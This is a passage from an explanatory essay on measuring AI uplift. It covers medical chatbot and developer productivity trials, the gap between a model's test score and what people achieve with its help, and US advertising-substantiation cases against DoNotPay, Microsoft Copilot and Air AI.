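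This is good evidence that a model can recover much of what users leave out. Breda and colleagues attribute the failures in the British trial largely to users leaving out or misrepresenting information. But more than half of the loss in that trial came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. *SymptomAI* also did not measure what users concluded from the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses, including whether they should go to hospital.

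Google's researchers later tried a similar redesign for people preparing to see a doctor. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated the structured chatbots' conversations as more comprehensive than a plain chatbot's and about as safe. Users also felt better prepared and more confident about what to ask. These ratings don't show whether anyone made a better decision.

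The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot designed to interview its users can close part of the gap. We don't know whether people now act on good advice more often, and we can't find out from a new model's exam results.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, describes a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

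The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, and the tools dated from early 2025. The paper's likely explanations include the developers' deep knowledge of their own large projects, which the models lacked, and the time they spent checking and correcting the models' code. Someone new to a project might have gained more from the same tools, because they would have taken longer without them.

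METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because AI had become so useful that developers avoided working without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A participant in the first trial describes doing something similar in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so the 19% slowdown may also leave out some of the work on which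 AI helped most.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 4% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. It would save about 21% overall, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure 4%. Such a trial misses the tasks where AI helps most, whereas usage records miss the tasks people don't give a model because they expect it to do them badly.

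*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates an average speedup of 6%, and 12% on the tasks where developers expected the largest gains. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the estimate rises to 20%. METR concludes that newer tools probably speed these developers up, but that its method can no longer show by how much. Developers who run several agents at once also can't easily say how long one task took.

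Someone who worked on the first trial points out, in a reply on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that people with a lot of AI experience may become worse at programming without it. Measured uplift, the gain over working unaided, would then rise even if the tools had not improved.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few involved anything like a modern chatbot.

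Two of the experiments, which MIT Sloan uses to explain the findings, show how both results can be true.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the reviews, the uplift from AI was 14 points, but people would have done better by accepting all its answers. With the birds, the uplift was only 9 points, but people and AI together did better than either alone. Both results fit the wider pattern, in which combinations tended to beat either party alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is presumably because people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more promising results for creating content than for making decisions, though most of their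 data concerned decisions.

For a decision with a right answer, a simple formula shows what uplift depends on:

uplift = (1 − h) × a × s − h × (1 − a) × m

Here h is the chance that the person would be right alone, and a is the chance that the system's advice is right. s is the chance that a person who is wrong accepts good advice, and m is the chance that a person who is right accepts bad advice. The formula assumes that the advice is equally likely to be right whether or not the person would have been right alone.

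If h is 50%, a is 80%, s is 40% and m is 30%, the system corrects 16% of all answers and spoils 3%, for an uplift of 13 points. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the same system corrects 3.2% and spoils 5.4%, so the expert does slightly worse with it. If the expert is harder to mislead and m falls to 5%, the uplift is about 2 points.

Data from Ada's users give real figures for the last two quantities. In 170 cases the users were wrong and the app was right, and they switched to the correct answer in 63 of them. In 29 cases the users were right and the app was wrong, and they followed the app in eight of them. The net gain was 55 correct answers, and it would have been 141 if they had always followed the app. These users would have benefited from trusting the app more, but doing the same with a system that is wrong more often would do harm.

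How much a model helps people also depends on how much room they have to improve. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, on a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. These students had far more medical training than the public, so they may have been better at describing a case to the model and judging its suggestions.

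*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others. The adjusted estimate slightly favoured the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Treatment failed so rarely that the trial would have had trouble detecting a benefit even from a useful system.

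Uplift also depends on what the system replaces. The British control group had search engines and a good public health website, which may be why the people with models did worse. The same models might have helped if the control group had had no source of information.

### A model's score is neither a floor nor a ceiling

A model's score when tested alone sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how well people will do with its help. People using Llama 3 named a relevant condition only about a third as often as Llama 3 did alone, while people identifying birds did much better with AI than the AI did by itself.

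The format of a test can also hide what a model would do in conversation. One study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. But Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the study forced the model to choose a letter from A to D and stopped it from asking questions. The five newer models they tested judged urgency 6.4 points more accurately when given messages written as a patient would write them than when given the exam format. Their test had no human users, so it shows little about what people would do with the better advice.

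Testers who want to know whether a product helps its users should therefore report results for people alone, the model alone and the two together. If people using the model do worse than the model alone, they are probably leaving out information or rejecting good advice, and a better interface may help more than a better model.

Such trials are slow as well as expensive. The British trial was published sixteen months after its last conversation. Testing a model alone can still rule out one that gives bad answers even with all the facts. Trials with people are most worthwhile where users have to describe a problem themselves or choose between suggestions they can't check. A bookkeeper who gives a model a complete set of accounts to reconcile, and can check the totals, will probably get results closer to the model's score when tested alone than someone who types "my head hurts".

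## What DoNotPay and Microsoft Copilot were advertised to do, and the evidence

Advertisers also make claims about uplift, usually without a trial to support them. In the United States, a company that says its product makes people faster, or can do a lawyer's job, must have evidence before it publishes the claim. Two cases that ended in 2025 applied this standard to AI products with many uses. They concerned DoNotPay, an online subscription service advertised as a "robot lawyer", and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs.

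### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies the seller has grounds for making it, and that buyers would rely on it less if they knew the seller was guessing. An advertiser without such grounds breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC often drops a case when later evidence proves the claim.

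The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. The rule also covers claims that an advertisement implies, if that interpretation is reasonable.

These factors don't set a single standard of evidence for a product advertised as doing almost anything. The same advertising claim needs strong evidence for drafting leases, where a mistake can cost a landlord thousands of dollars, but only weak evidence for writing party invitations, where a clumsy result does little harm. The claim also doesn't list the tasks to check, and neither does the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which refers to a "wide range of distinct tasks."

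The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* specifies that advertisers must have evidence for a claim when they make it. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant every few months therefore has to consider whether last year's tests still apply to the product it is selling.

### A robot lawyer for two hundred areas of law

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for help with parking tickets, refunds and legal disputes. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it fought companies and the government "across two hundred areas of the law". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and contracts tailored to each customer, including leases and prenuptial agreements. Its website credited the Los Angeles Times with praise that came from a high-school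 student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

DoNotPay collected very little of the information a lawyer would need. When a customer wanted to sue for assault, the chatbot asked only for a "short phrase" about the incident. It then invited further questions or concerns, but answered all of them with a note on how to edit the customer's profile. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be expensive.

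DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of those features' output, and it had not hired lawyers to do so. The service combined chatbot software with a language-processing model and a connection to ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that none of these had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of American laws and court decisions.

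In its complaint, the FTC described subscribers who received documents that were unfit for use, but it gave no error rate. It didn't need one, because its first count alleged that DoNotPay's claims were false or unsubstantiated, and the missing tests were enough to support "unsubstantiated". In another count, the FTC alleged that claims were simply false. DoNotPay had said it could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and it had advertised customised leases at times when that feature was unavailable.

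DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over ‘World’s First Robot Lawyer’* reports that the company said the case involved a few hundred customers and services it had long since discontinued.

The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, dated 14 January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that an online product performs a professional service as a professional would unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate.

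The order's definition of professional services includes bookkeeping, translation, medicine, teaching and design as well as law. If DoNotPay relaunched its product as a general assistant, it would need evidence for each profession it claimed to match. The order also requires DoNotPay to keep any test results and customer complaints that cast doubt on a claim until five years after it last uses that claim.

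The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the FTC's order against DoNotPay to require audits before a product's release and throughout its life. The FTC declined in its replies to public comments on *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), because the company would already need evidence before making any claim. That is consistent with a law about deception, but DoNotPay could comply by promising less, without doing more testing, and customers could still get bad leases.

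### One name for several products

The National Advertising Division (NAD) is part of a self-regulation system that the American advertising industry set up in 1971. It opened its review of Copilot on its own initiative and closed it on 30 May 2025. Its decision, *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), covers claims on Microsoft's website about files, applications and productivity.

Microsoft said Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data" and draft new content from a customer's documents. NAD accepted Microsoft's demonstrations as reasonable support for these claims, but it thought readers would also take the claims to mean that Copilot had no important limits on the type, length or number of files.

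Microsoft explained Copilot's limits on separate support pages. Copilot could summarise documents of up to 80,000 words, which Microsoft equated with about 60 pages, and rewrite up to 3,000 words, or about 10 pages. The page counts are inconsistent, because the second implies 300 words a page, and at that rate 80,000 words would fill more than 260 pages. A buyer with a 150-page report couldn't tell from the page counts whether it was too long to summarise.

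Microsoft argued that the limits made no difference to the average user. Few customers had complained about them, and in a typical working week very few uploads failed or produced a shortened answer because a file was too large. NAD agreed and asked for no changes. But these records, like other usage records, leave out tasks people don't try, such as uploading a contract they know is too long, and firms that never bought Copilot because of the limits.

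NAD was more critical of Microsoft's use of the name "Copilot" for several products with different abilities. Copilot in Word could create documents, and Copilot in PowerPoint could create slides. Business Chat, also sold under the Copilot name, could draw on a company's files and the web but could answer only in text. A user who asked it for a presentation had to copy the text into PowerPoint by hand. Yet Microsoft advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data" and Business Chat as helping "in the flow of work".

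Microsoft replied that its main audience was people who choose software for companies, who could ask questions during a sales process that typically took about nine months. Microsoft's limited customer feedback showed no sign of confusion. NAD answered that the website was open to everyone, including business buyers without technical knowledge, and that a later conversation can't correct a misleading advertisement. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the limits of Business Chat. NAD had no survey of how readers understood the advertising and relied on its own judgement, so it is uncertain how many buyers the shared name misled.

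### What 885 users said about themselves

Microsoft also advertised that "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive" after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks with Copilot. The figures came from a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a five-point scale, and nobody measured how much work they did.

NAD concluded that the survey was evidence of how productive people felt. It added that users know Copilot is supposed to raise productivity, which may influence their answers. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't show that the perceived gains are real. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

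Microsoft could also point out that the advertisement used the word "say", which showed readers that it was reporting opinions. NAD thought the exact percentages and periods still made the claim sound like a measured result, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Disclosure seems better, because customer opinions are useful to a buyer who knows they are opinions.

The rise from 67% to 75% is weak evidence that Copilot becomes more useful with practice. The survey appears to have compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, and those who disliked it may have stopped using it before the tenth week. If the three groups were equal in size, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of nearly 4 points.

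During the review, Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims. These included completing everyday tasks 29% faster, writing a first draft 43% faster and earning a return of 112% to 457% over three years. NAD therefore never judged the evidence behind them, although they came closest to measuring uplift.

Microsoft said it was pleased that NAD had recognised its evidence about Copilot's functions. It disagreed with NAD's conclusions about its phrasing and implied claims but agreed to follow the recommendations, which are not legally binding. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) says NAD's decisions still matter because regulators and lawyers suing a company can cite them. The FTC makes its own judgement and may object to a claim that NAD accepted, or accept one that NAD objected to.

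### Which evidence would fit which claim

Neither company could have supported all its claims with one kind of test.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| DoNotPay drafts a residential lease | Lawyers grade leases that the service wrote for varied landlords, tenants and states |
| DoNotPay works across two hundred areas of law | A test in every area, or a random sample with its coverage stated |
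| DoNotPay operates like a human lawyer | Lawyers compare its work with other lawyers' work without knowing who wrote which, on a sample of legal tasks |
| Copilot summarises large documents | A test at several lengths up to a published limit |
| Copilot works seamlessly across applications | The same requests in each application, with a count of the manual steps |
| Copilot helps people finish everyday tasks 29% faster | A controlled trial on a sample of everyday tasks, measuring both time and quality |

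Testing all two hundred areas of law would be expensive. As with Epoch AI's charts, DoNotPay would need 59 successes in a row in each area to be confident of a success rate of at least 95%. That comes to 11,800 acceptable documents, and a lawyer would have to read each one.

If DoNotPay tested 59 requests drawn at random from all the areas and found no failures, it could be equally confident about its average success rate. But the service might still fail every time in ten of the areas, because that would lower the average only to 95%. The sample would also cover fewer than 30% of the areas. It would support an advertisement about average performance across the whole list, as long as the company stated the coverage, but not a promise about defamation letters in particular.

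The number of participants needed to test Copilot's speed claim depends on how much time it saves. If the standard deviation of task times is half the average, a trial with about 47 people using Copilot and 47 working without it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 29% saving. Detecting a 5% saving with the same probability would take about 1,570 people in each group. A company that expects a large benefit can test it on a few common tasks in a small trial, but testing a claim about "everyday tasks" would require a sample of what office workers do every day.

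### An agent for 5,000 applications

In 2026, an FTC action over claims about AI agents ended in a settlement with Air AI. According to the FTC's complaint (2025), the company sold business coaching with a set of AI tools called the "Air AI Access Card". DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) quotes Air AI's promise of an agent that could act across "5,000 plus applications". Air AI also told buyers that the agent could work on its own and let them replace employees or avoid hiring them. The FTC alleged that the agent failed at basic functions. DLA Piper thinks this may be the first US consumer protection case about either AI agents or the replacement of staff.

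The number of applications an agent can connect to is a poor measure of what it can do. It may connect to a calendar and still book the wrong day, so the company would need to test specific tasks in a stated sample of the applications. Evidence that the agent can replace an employee would have to cover the whole job, including the parts that someone else must do or check.

In March 2026 the FTC announced a proposed order with an $18 million judgment against Air AI and its operators. Because they could not pay, the FTC agreed to collect $50,000 and suspend the rest. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services. Such orders take effect only when a judge approves them.

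The settlement offers little guidance on how to prove that an agent has broad abilities. Many of the charges concerned promised earnings and refunds, which the FTC could challenge without a benchmark. But the settlement does show that exaggerated AI claims can harm small businesses as well as consumers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases about such claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the last eight involved marketing to other businesses. Fleischaker counts more, with over a dozen cases in 2025 alone.

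*Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports that NAD did find enough evidence in the same month for a narrower claim, that an AI-based nursery product could tell parents whether a crying baby might be sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry. The claim named five states, so the seller knew what it had to test.

### Praise too vague to prove

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, which a legal guide from the US advertisers' association ANA (2024) describes as obvious hyperbole and claims that nobody can measure. The argument for this exception is that people already discount such claims. No experiment could show that an assistant is "a brighter way to work", and a law requiring such proof would ban harmless enthusiasm.

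Britain's Advertising Standards Authority takes a similar view in its August 2026 guidance, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*. It suggests that claims about something as "nebulous" as productivity may count as puffery or opinion, and cites a car insurance advertisement that it allowed to promise a solution to people's problems. Objective claims still need proof. For example, a company that advertises an AI diet assistant as able to calculate the nutrients in a meal from a photograph must have evidence of its accuracy.

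ANA's guide says that the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. DoNotPay used "robot lawyer", which might be puffery elsewhere, beside a list of legal documents and a price. NAD consulted a dictionary and interpreted "seamlessly", which sounds like ordinary praise, to mean that users could move between applications without interruption.

The exception is harder to apply to AI assistants than to most products. Everyone knows that a kitchen knife can't do "anything", so the exaggeration is obvious. But an assistant that writes software and explains a blood test might plausibly draft a lease too, and many buyers can't judge where its abilities end. A company should therefore expect some readers to take "handles any task" literally, particularly if the advertisement also shows several difficult tasks.

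The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague. A seller that publishes success rates for 50 named tasks tells customers much more about what they are buying than a competitor that promises only "a brighter way to work." But the first seller also takes a greater legal risk, because it must be able to defend all 50 rates, while the competitor has nothing to defend.
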